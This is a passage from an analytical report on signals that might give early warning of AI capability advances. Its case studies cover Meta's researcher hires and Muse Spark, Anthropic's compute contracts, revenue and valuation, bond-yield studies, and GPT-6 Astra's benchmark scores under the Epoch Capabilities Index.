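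The figures for pay are less reliable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called this dishonest in a staff meeting. Both men had something to gain, since OpenAI wanted to keep its researchers and Meta's other employees might ask for more pay. Later press reports mention packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

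Meta's accounts don't show how much the recruits were paid. Share-based pay for the whole company rose by $3.7 billion in 2025, to $20.4 billion. In June, the press reported rumours of a 50-person team. If 50 recruits had each earned shares at a rate of $100 million a year from July, they would account for $2.5 billion, or about two thirds of the increase. That seems high for a company with almost 79,000 employees, but it is possible. At $10 million a year each, they would account for only $250 million, which would be hard to detect in the total.

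Reports of departures began within weeks, and some were wrong. Journalists counted Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal among those leaving TBD Lab, the small group building the new models, but Meta confirmed that neither had started work there. Ethan Knight did start but reportedly left in less than a month. Chaya Nayak, who left for OpenAI, had managed products elsewhere in the division.

### From the hires to Muse Spark

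Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through its app and website, at first only in the United States. That was 304 days after the first report of the Scale talks and 282 days after the memo. For comparison, xAI's announcement of Colossus 1 gave 257 days' notice of Grok 3. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months spent rebuilding Meta's pre-training methods, which puts the start around July 2025, just after the recruits arrived. An outsider could therefore have known about the team before it had done much work.

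The recruits' careers also gave some idea of what they would build. Going by Zuckerberg's descriptions, eight of the 11 had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI or Google. In early July 2025 Semafor inferred from their backgrounds that Meta was working on reasoning models that could also handle speech and images. Muse Spark fits that description. But OpenAI and Google already sold such models, so anyone might have guessed that Meta wanted one too. The careers did not indicate how good Muse Spark would be, or that it would be relatively weak at programming.

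Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). The test was independent, although Meta provided early access to the model. The hiring was therefore an early sign of Meta catching up, as DeepSeek did with R1, rather than of a capability jump at the frontier.

Meta kept closing the gap with the leading model. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 in July 2026, nine points behind, and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 in August, seven points behind. The April model's score had dropped from 52 to 43 because Artificial Analysis had changed the index, as its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) shows. Comparing the originally published scores of 52 in April and 51 in July would therefore suggest that Meta had made no progress, when it had gained eight points on the revised index.

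Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, 451 days after the first report and 429 after the memo. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) scores the version then generally available at 61. A stronger setting, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62, behind only two Anthropic models. GPT-6 Astra, released a day later, scored 61 on the same version of the index, 4.1.1. On version 4.3, however, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Muse Spark 1.3* puts Astra at 53 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 48, so whether Meta had overtaken OpenAI depended on the choice of tests. Zuckerberg's estimate of reaching the frontier in the "next year or so" was roughly right if the frontier means the leading group of developers.

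### Researchers or chips

Meta's capital expenditure rose by $33 billion, from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. That increase was almost nine times the increase in share-based pay and more than twice the price of the Scale stake. If influence were proportional to spending, chips and buildings would explain most of Meta's recovery.

The timing makes this doubtful for the first Muse Spark. Some of the money went into sites still under construction, such as Prometheus. Spending had also been growing before Llama 4, from $28 billion in 2023, but had not produced a competitive model. An official who relied on capital expenditure in early 2025 would have expected too much of Meta.

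Meta attributes Muse Spark's performance to better methods. Its engineers trained a series of small models and calculated that the new approach needed less than a tenth of the training compute to match Llama 4 Maverick, their previous model. Meta also describes Muse Spark as small, so size is unlikely to explain its performance. This supports crediting the researchers Meta hired, although the compute estimate comes from the company and is extrapolated from small models.

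Part of the gain may be a recovery from an unusually poor model. If efficiency follows a bell curve with the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found, a tenfold improvement lifts a model from the 10th percentile to about the 62nd, only slightly above average. Some of the new methods would probably have reached Meta anyway, since DeepSeek had published its method for training reasoning models in January 2025.

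Other developers were also improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six laboratories had a model above 50 in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. One was the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 scored 57, six points more than Meta's model. Meta shared this rise with its competitors, so its hiring campaign can't explain it.

The researchers probably contributed more to the April model than the 2025 spending did, and chips may have mattered more for the later versions. Nobody outside Meta can quantify either contribution. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's size, design or training data, so even a rough estimate of its training compute is impossible. The Scale deal also added a third factor besides talent and compute, closer access to a supplier of training data.

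### Ways of tracking researchers

Meta's campaign was easy to follow because Zuckerberg's memo leaked. An office that wanted to watch every developer would need more systematic sources. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Delay | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional profiles, such as LinkedIn | Weeks to months | Broad in the United States, patchy in China | Old entries, vague job titles |
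| Authorship of papers | Months to a year after the work | Only people whose employers let them publish | Merged records of namesakes, former employers |
| Samples of conference authors | A year or more | One conference, mostly open research | Chance: about ten percentage points either way with 100 people |
| Retention ratios (share of recruits still employed after a set time) | As long as the set time, often two years | Companies with enough profiles | Dismissals look like resignations, and young companies have few cases |
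| Visa records | About a quarter for US employers' applications | Foreign staff on certain visas | An application is not a hire, and the stated salary leaves out shares |
| Job advertisements | Days | Openly advertised posts | One advertisement may stand for several jobs or none |

Job advertisements are the quickest source but would not have shown this campaign. *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025) reports a rumour that Zuckerberg was recruiting in person at his homes. Visa records would not have shown any American recruits, and a move between two US employers can look routine even when the researcher is exceptional.

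In May 2025, a few weeks before the Scale talks became public, the investment firm SignalFire published its *State of Talent Report*, which drew on professional profiles. It found that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

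These figures did not indicate which capabilities would improve or when, although Anthropic's models did lead the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026. Meta ranked last in the same figures just before it began to recover. Anthropic's fast growth also gave its staff a financial reason to stay. The eight-to-one ratio does not show how many people were involved.

Movements between countries are slower and easier to measure. The research group MacroPolo classified authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they took their first degree and where they worked. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. MacroPolo did not publish the 2022 results until 2024. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked in the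 United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent.

Like the Hoover Institution's count of DeepSeek authors who had never left China, these data describe a country's long-term capacity. An official can't use them to predict which company will release a strong model next spring.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

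Prominent researchers have also left to start companies, and two cases help show that a famous name is often a misleading indicator. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Investors put billions of dollars into both companies, and Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence before recruiting Scale's chief executive.

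Safe Superintelligence had released nothing by the end of 2025. Its founders had announced that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, so outsiders can infer little from the lack of a release. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open models from other developers. Tinker doesn't show that the company can build a frontier model of its own.

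Neither company appears to have been among the six laboratories that scored above 50 in July 2026. In the scores Artificial Analysis published that month, the six were Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, another Chinese developer. By Kaminsky and colleagues' 24-month rule, Safe Superintelligence became a false alarm in June 2026, while Thinking Machines Lab remains undecided until February 2027. The rule may be too strict for a company that intends to spend years on research, but without a deadline no founder could count as a false alarm.

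O'Brien lists three similar deals from 2024, in which Microsoft hired the leaders of Inflection AI, Amazon those of Adept and Google those of Character.AI. Two years after their deals, Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six laboratories either. Google already had frontier models when it made its deal, so its case is hard to score. That leaves Meta's success and two apparent failures. These cases are too few to calculate a false-alarm rate, and O'Brien chose the deals as examples, but they give reason to doubt that an expensive hire is a reliable warning.

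### What departures can mean

Departures are harder to interpret than arrivals, which at least show where a company is spending its money. On 9 September 2026, Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported the departure of Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had moved to Meta. His reasons are unknown, but one unnamed source said he had waited until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant. If so, he left after an advance, and an analyst who took his departure as a sign of trouble would have been misled.

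Some researchers leave because they disagree with the direction of the work. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for 12 years, doubted that language models could reason or plan, and left during the overhaul. Observers could learn more from his departure about his scientific views than about Muse Spark. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to products. Such a disagreement could be a valuable warning, since a safety researcher may have seen an unreleased model, but it could equally be about budgets or management.

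Employees with valuable shares have a reason to stay until they can sell them, so several may leave soon after a share sale without any change in the research. Higher pay can also keep unhappy employees from leaving. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI started revising its pay and preparing "creative" ways to keep people after Meta's campaign began. A low departure rate at OpenAI afterwards might have reflected the new packages more than confidence in its next model.

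Some people also leave because they are laid off. Meta (2026) cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, between two successful releases. Its official June headcount still included them, and most were not due to drop out of the figures until the end of September. Profile data would have shown a wave of departures from a company whose models were improving rapidly.

News coverage is also selective. The researchers who appear in it are those whom a company wants to show off or a rival wants to complain about losing. Less famous specialists, such as engineers who keep thousands of chips working together, may matter as much but get no coverage. A company can also hide a promising project by keeping its staff off papers and asking them to leave their job titles vague. Although faking a hiring campaign on Meta's scale would be expensive, since the Scale stake alone cost $14.3 billion, a company can easily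 exaggerate the importance of 11 people in a memo.

### Case record

Meta's hires correctly indicated, about ten months ahead, that a lagging developer would catch up. They did not indicate a jump at the frontier, and Meta produced none in this period. Safe Superintelligence counts as a false alarm over a 24-month window.

| Date | Kind of evidence | What it showed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Researchers | Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence | No frontier model within 24 months |
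| February 2025 | Researchers | Murati's new company, Thinking Machines Lab | Undecided until February 2027 |
| 8 June 2025 | Investment | Press report of Meta's talks with Scale AI | 304 days before Muse Spark |
| 12 June 2025 | Investment and researchers | $14.3 billion stake and Wang's move, both confirmed | 300 days before Muse Spark |
| 30 June 2025 | Researchers | 11 named recruits, most with experience of reasoning models | 282 days before Muse Spark, 429 before Muse Spark 1.3 |
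| Summer 2025 | Researchers | Early departures, some wrongly reported | More than six months before Muse Spark |
| 28 January 2026 | Investment | Capital expenditure of $72.2 billion in 2025, with $115 to $135 billion planned for 2026 | 70 days before Muse Spark |
| 8 April 2026 | Benchmarks | Muse Spark at 52, behind three models | Day of release |
| 2 September 2026 | Benchmarks | Muse Spark 1.3 at 61, or 62 in a limited preview | Day of release |
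| 9 September 2026 | Researchers | Report of Tulloch's departure | One week after Muse Spark 1.3 |
| Late November 2026 | Chips | Meta's Prometheus site at about 810 MW | After both releases |

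## Funding, spending and revenue in the case of Anthropic

Unlike Meta, which could pay for its recovery out of advertising profits, Anthropic had no other business to draw on and had to raise or earn nearly everything it spent on computing. If funding, spending and revenue give early warning of capability jumps, they should do so in Anthropic's case. Anthropic also filed accounts for its initial public offering in October 2026, so outsiders can now check many of the figures it had announced earlier.

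Capital committed to future computing comes before the chips and could precede a model by a year or more. Revenue mostly comes after a model, because customers have to use it before they pay. Valuations can move at any time, since they reflect publicity and investors' hopes as well as sales.

### Announcements and accounts

Most of the financial entries below come from *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a guide by AllMind, which sells financial data tools. The guide attributes each figure to a company statement or a filing. The run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year.

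| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Run rate about $1 billion | Company |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet released | Company |
| 3 March 2025 | $3.5 billion raised at a valuation of $61.5 billion | Company |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude 4 released | Company |
| 2 September 2025 | $13 billion raised at $183 billion; run rate over $5 billion | Company |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 released | Company |
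| 23 October 2025 | Agreement for up to a million of Google's AI chips (TPUs), worth "tens of billions" | Company |
| 12 November 2025 | $50 billion plan for US data centres with Fluidstack | Company |
| 18 November 2025 | $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud; Microsoft and Nvidia pledge up to $15 billion | Company |
| End of 2025 | Run rate about $9 billion | Company |
| Early February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 released | Company |
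| 12 February 2026 | $30 billion raised at $380 billion; run rate $14 billion | Company |
| 6 April 2026 | Run rate above $30 billion; Google and Broadcom to supply more TPUs from 2027 | Company |
| 20 April 2026 | Over $100 billion committed to Amazon's cloud over ten years; Amazon invests $5 billion | Company and Amazon filing |
| 6 May 2026 | Lease of xAI's Colossus 1 | Company and SpaceX filing |
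| 28 May 2026 | $65 billion raised at $965 billion; run rate above $47 billion | Company |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released | Company |
| Late August 2026 | Computing deals with Nscale (about $45 billion) and Lambda ($35 billion) | Press, partly from unnamed sources |
| 26 October 2026 | First public accounts | Filing |
| 19 November 2026 | Shares begin trading | Market price |

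A company chooses how to calculate its run rate and announces it without an audit, but Anthropic's figures agree well with its accounts. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $11.56 billion. Four times that is about $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced in May. If the run rate had grown at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, the year's revenue would have been about $3.6 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the actual figure as $4.6 billion, so the announcements do not seem to have exaggerated growth.

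Press reports of past results were also accurate. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gave the quarterly figure ten weeks before the filing. Forecasts were much less accurate. In December 2025, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that the company expected a run rate of around $26 billion in 2026, but its run rate had passed $30 billion by 6 April.

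### From a contract to working chips

When Anthropic announced the $50 billion plan in November 2025, its revenue run rate was still below $9 billion. Other companies borrowed nearly $50 billion for the buildout, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay rent, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

Anthropic leases TPU systems for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company borrows from investors to buy the systems and repays the debt with Anthropic's lease payments. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of systems. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic deploys more TPUs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest protected portion pays 5.75 percent interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. The protected lenders are also repaid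 first, which explains part of the difference.

The buildings have separate loans. Before construction began, five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack rents the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic, while Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack defaults.

An outsider can use these figures to estimate the size of similar deals. The building loans come to about $10.6 million per megawatt and the chip loans to at most $34.5 million per megawatt, so a $10 billion loan for comparable chips suggests at least 290 MW.

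The chips arrive slowly, and lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment comes in. By August 2026, nine months after the announcement, the first racks were going into service. Epoch AI expects investors to have paid out about $24 billion, or 70 percent of the chip debt, by summer 2027, some 20 months after the announcement. If training and testing then take as long as they did for Grok 3 (168 days from full cluster to release), a model that needs most of this capacity would appear around the end of 2027, about two years after the contract was announced.

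The same contract was not a real warning of the models that came out sooner. Opus 4.6 followed it by three months and Fable 5 by seven, and Anthropic almost certainly trained both on other chips. The same is true of Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, so any match between the November announcement and that model's capabilities would be a coincidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, places Mythos Preview above Anthropic's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

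Delays also depend on whether the chips already exist. Anthropic seems to have been using all of Colossus 1 within a month of announcing the lease. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale* (2026) relays reports that the roughly 460 MW in that deal will become available only in 2027. Hut 8 is still building the data centre for Lambda's contract, according to Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda*. A lease of working chips gives officials less warning than a construction contract, but more confidence that the capacity will exist.

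### Funding rounds and total commitments

Funding rounds were a later signal than computing contracts. By mid-November 2025 Anthropic had committed to at least $80 billion of computing but had raised only $16.5 billion in that year's two large rounds. The next round closed in February 2026. The announced amounts also overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money twice. Anthropic stated that the February round included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had already pledged, and the May round included $15 billion of earlier commitments.

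In early September 2026, public documents showed only part of the computing that Anthropic had ordered. AllMind could find about $225 billion of commitments with a stated dollar value. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in its amended filing of 2 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It may have signed some of the additional commitments between those dates. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a lower New York Times tally of up to $807 billion and notes that some agreements are conditional.

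The most useful figure in the filing for early warning is probably the $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $18 billion a year, so the amount due is almost four times the annual rate. The two figures follow different accounting rules, since a purchase due now may provide computing for years, but the difference still suggests that capacity for training or serving customers will grow very fast.

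Paying for computing capacity doesn't determine when a model appears. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. That delay would not have shown up in any loan agreement or building permit.

### Why capital expenditure totals say little about one model

According to Epoch AI, industry-wide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, account for much of it. But the total can't be used to identify the next model or its developer.

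Most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Google builds computing capacity for its own models, its cloud customers and Anthropic. Anthropic also buys from Amazon and Microsoft, and Microsoft also supplies OpenAI. If Microsoft's spending doubled, an analyst would not know which developer would benefit.

Anthropic's TPU deal equals about 3.5 percent of one year's total capital expenditure, and lenders are spreading it over more than a year, so a developer could double an order of that size without visibly changing the total. Some of the equipment may also not appear in any cloud company's capital expenditure, because AI XPV Platform owns the racks and the project companies own the buildings. Even one company's total can mislead, as when Meta's expenditure rose before the disappointing Llama 4.

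Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. Worldwide totals would then be a better guide to how fast those developers can grow, though still not to which of them will make an advance.

### Revenue comes after release

Anthropic's customers mostly pay according to how much they use its models (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026), so a model can't generate much revenue before customers have access to it.

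Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, but a US government directive three days later led it to disable both for all customers until 30 June. The $11.56 billion that Anthropic earned in the second quarter therefore came almost entirely from older models.

Run-rate revenue also grew fastest after a release. Its doubling time was about 67 days from the end of 2025 to 12 February 2026, and about 48 days from then until 6 April, the two months after Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may not explain all of the faster growth, because Anthropic had launched more than thirty products and features in January. Existing customers were also using Claude far more, and in September 2026 they were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

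Revenue can still help to produce later models. Matt Jacobson, whose firm has led several of Anthropic's funding rounds, told Semafor that growth early in 2026 had exceeded investors' expectations and left them wondering where the computing power would come from. The xAI lease provided it, at least temporarily. Higher revenue also makes it easier to borrow for the next set of chips. But an official looking for that effect would do better to track the contracts themselves.

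### Ten times the revenue for 15 points

The AI Futures Project has estimated a direct link between revenue and capability. In its data, annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. For revenue R₁ at one date and R₂ at a later one:

implied rise in ECI = 15 × log₁₀(R₂ ÷ R₁)

Anthropic's rise from $9 billion to $47 billion gives 15 × log₁₀(5.2), or about 11 points. Over the same months, the ECI of the best available models rose only about 7 points, from 154.7 to 161.3.

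This is not a fair test, because the rule refers to the revenue of the leading AI developer. At the start of 2026 that was OpenAI, which had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI. Assuming Anthropic had taken the lead by May, growth from OpenAI's $25 billion to Anthropic's $47 billion implies a rise of 4 points. If OpenAI's run rate was $20 billion at the end of 2025, the implied rise is 5.6 points. The second figure is close to the actual rise, given that Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for individual models from 2024 and 2025 are mostly three to five points wide.

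Applying the rule to Anthropic alone would have been a mistake, but it would have seemed to work for a while. Ninefold growth during 2025 implies a gain of 14 points, exactly what the frontier has gained per year since September 2024. By May 2026 the same calculation would have put the frontier four points too high, or more than three months of normal progress. An official might have suspected a hidden jump in capability when customers were only using existing models more.

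The AI Futures Project uses the rule for long-range forecasts and acknowledges that it leaves out profit margins and the share of computing that serves customers. A reader commenting on the project's blog adds that competition can hold revenue down no matter how capable the models become. Another reader distrusts the measure because suppliers finance some of the spending. That worry has some basis in Anthropic's case, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all invest in the company and sell it computing.

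### Valuations

Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while its annualized revenue rose about ninefold. The valuation was roughly 37 times annualized revenue in September, 27 times in February and 21 times in May. Revenue growth could therefore explain the whole increase in valuation, so the increase is little separate evidence that investors foresaw a more capable model. Investors may have seen Fable 5 before the May round, which closed 12 days before the model's release, but the valuation doesn't show whether they did.

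Later changes in Anthropic's valuation had even less to do with models. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after Anthropic showed them financial details. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at just over $97. The company's value fell by about $250 billion in those few hours, counting all the shares that employees and others have a right to.

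Prediction markets did no better. On 3 September, prices on Polymarket implied an 88.5 percent chance that Anthropic would list its shares by the end of October, but it listed on 19 November. One failure doesn't discredit an 88.5 percent forecast, but a listing date is easier to predict than when a secret model will be ready.

### Bond yields and share prices

Bond prices might provide information about investors' expectations for AI that no single company controls. A bond's yield is the annual return it pays at its current price. In theory, yields on safe government bonds should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect a catastrophe.

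In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026, revised from a 2025 version), Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. On average, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.04) for a window of 15 trading days either side of a release. For a 30-day window the p-value was 0.13, which is not conventionally significant.

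Yields began to fall roughly 10 to 15 days before release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the models. Only this early decline could serve as a warning. But it is an average over 30 releases, and an official who saw a single fall in yields could not tell whether an upcoming release or an inflation report had caused it, let alone identify the developer.

Whether yield movements around AI model releases reflect capability is disputed. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, about half of them open models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was almost zero. He found no meaningful difference by model performance or distance from the frontier, although stronger models should have moved yields more if investors were reacting to capability.

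Andrews and Farboodi found that the fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Their results were similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly released open models. Björkegren found no such pattern in his sample. There are still too few releases to settle the disagreement.

Even a reliable fall in yields could mean that investors expect less growth or think a catastrophe is less likely. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that it could also mean investors expect more growth, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending and so makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully believed in it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI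 Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model combines growth of 11 percent with interest rates near zero. He advises caution in using long-term yields to infer what investors expect of AI.

Share prices are a better way to distinguish between releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares usually move with AI stocks to companies whose shares do not. The first group gained about 1.1 percent more over the three days around a frontier developer's release, but only 0.3 percent more around releases by other developers. About two fifths of the 1.1 percent difference came on the day before the release, which is too little notice to be of much use to a government.

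### Case record

Anthropic's contracts correctly indicated that its computing capacity would grow, up to 20 months before most of the chips were due. The larger signal remains unresolved because, as of November 2026, no model that depended on the new capacity had confirmed it. Revenue and valuations mostly followed releases or moved for other reasons.

| Date | Kind of evidence | What it showed | Timing |
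|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Investment: contract | $50 billion plan for data centres | About nine months before the first racks; resulting models unresolved |
| December 2025 | Investment: press report | Expected run rate of $26 billion in 2026 | Exceeded by 6 April |
| 12 February 2026 | Investment: funding round | $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion | One week after Opus 4.6 |
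| 6 April 2026 | Investment: revenue | Run rate above $30 billion | Two months after Opus 4.6 |
| 6 May 2026 | Investment and chips | Lease of Colossus 1 | Apparently in full use within a month |
| 28 May 2026 | Investment: revenue | Run rate above $47 billion, implying too large a rise in ECI if applied to Anthropic alone | 12 days before Fable 5, but from older models |
| October 2026 | Investment: valuation | Fall from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion | After financial disclosures |
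| 2 November 2026 | Investment: filing | $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months | Unresolved |
| 2022 to 2025 | Investment: bond yields | Average fall around 30 releases | From 10 to 15 days before release, not readable for a single model |

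## Public benchmarks in the case of GPT-6 Astra

Benchmark scores measure the model itself, unlike revenue and contracts. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The first scores appeared the same day, and some suggested a much larger advance than others.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do. However, Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was close to the existing trend.

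### A large advance on some tests and none on others

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that wastes moves loses points even if it finishes the game. Ordinary players lose points for the same reason, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

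The best model scored 0.50 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on 24 July, and Astra reached 62.7 percent six weeks later. The table shows this rise alongside other results.

| Measure | Earlier model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard test software | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 97.6% |
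| ExploitBench, attacks on software flaws | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% |
| ECI | 165 (best earlier model) | 167 |
| ECI, software engineering only | 167 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 164 |
| Artificial Analysis index on 3 September | 61 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 61 |

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives slightly lower overall ECI scores, 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but the same gap. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, a record. OpenAI's own launch tables showed Astra in fourth place on the Artificial Analysis index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

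Astra's Artificial Analysis result depended on the version of the index, as Meta's had. On 3 September, Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised its index and found Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years at most. When it is new, most models score near zero, and once models have mastered it they all score near the top. Epoch AI built the ECI to compare models across longer periods, including models that have never taken the same test. Its equation, in the form that Lewis gives, is:

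score of model m on benchmark b = σ[α_b × (C_m − D_b)]

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Here σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. (Elsewhere σ means the typical distance from a trend.) The US government evaluators at CAISI used the same kind of equation for DeepSeek V4, but the ECI adds a slope, α, for each benchmark. When the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark separates models well but only within a narrow range of capability.

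An invented example shows how overlapping tests allow comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A scores 27 percent on it, which puts its capability at −1, and model B scores 88 percent, which puts its capability at 2. Model B also scores 27 percent on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark must have difficulty 3. Model C takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50 percent, which puts its capability at 3, four units above model A's. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to best fit the whole collection of scores.

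The units are arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each model needs at least four benchmark results. New results can shift an older model's score even when its own results have not changed, which may explain the one-point differences between Lee's figures and others.

Combining benchmarks makes sense because they mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is 0.79 for pairs in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects. Some of this similarity is uninformative, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019.

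To estimate the trend before Astra, Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. Using data from 1 September, the line reaches 165.3 on the day of Astra's release, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. The 13 models typically lie about 1.2 points from the line. Edison's threshold for a jump is 2.5 times that distance, so Astra would have needed a score of about 168.2. Its score of 167 was 1.7 points above the line, or about six weeks of normal progress. Lee's figure of 166 was less than a point above the line.

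OpenAI's o1, by contrast, qualifies as a jump. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the record-setting models that did not reason at length before answering. In December 2024, o1 scored 8.4 points above that line, exceeding the threshold of about 5 points. But Epoch AI created the index only in 2025, so nobody could have seen this result at the time.

### Why equal steps on a scale may not be equal steps in capability

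Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes this for the ECI and every other measure of AI capability. He wrote the essay as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought.

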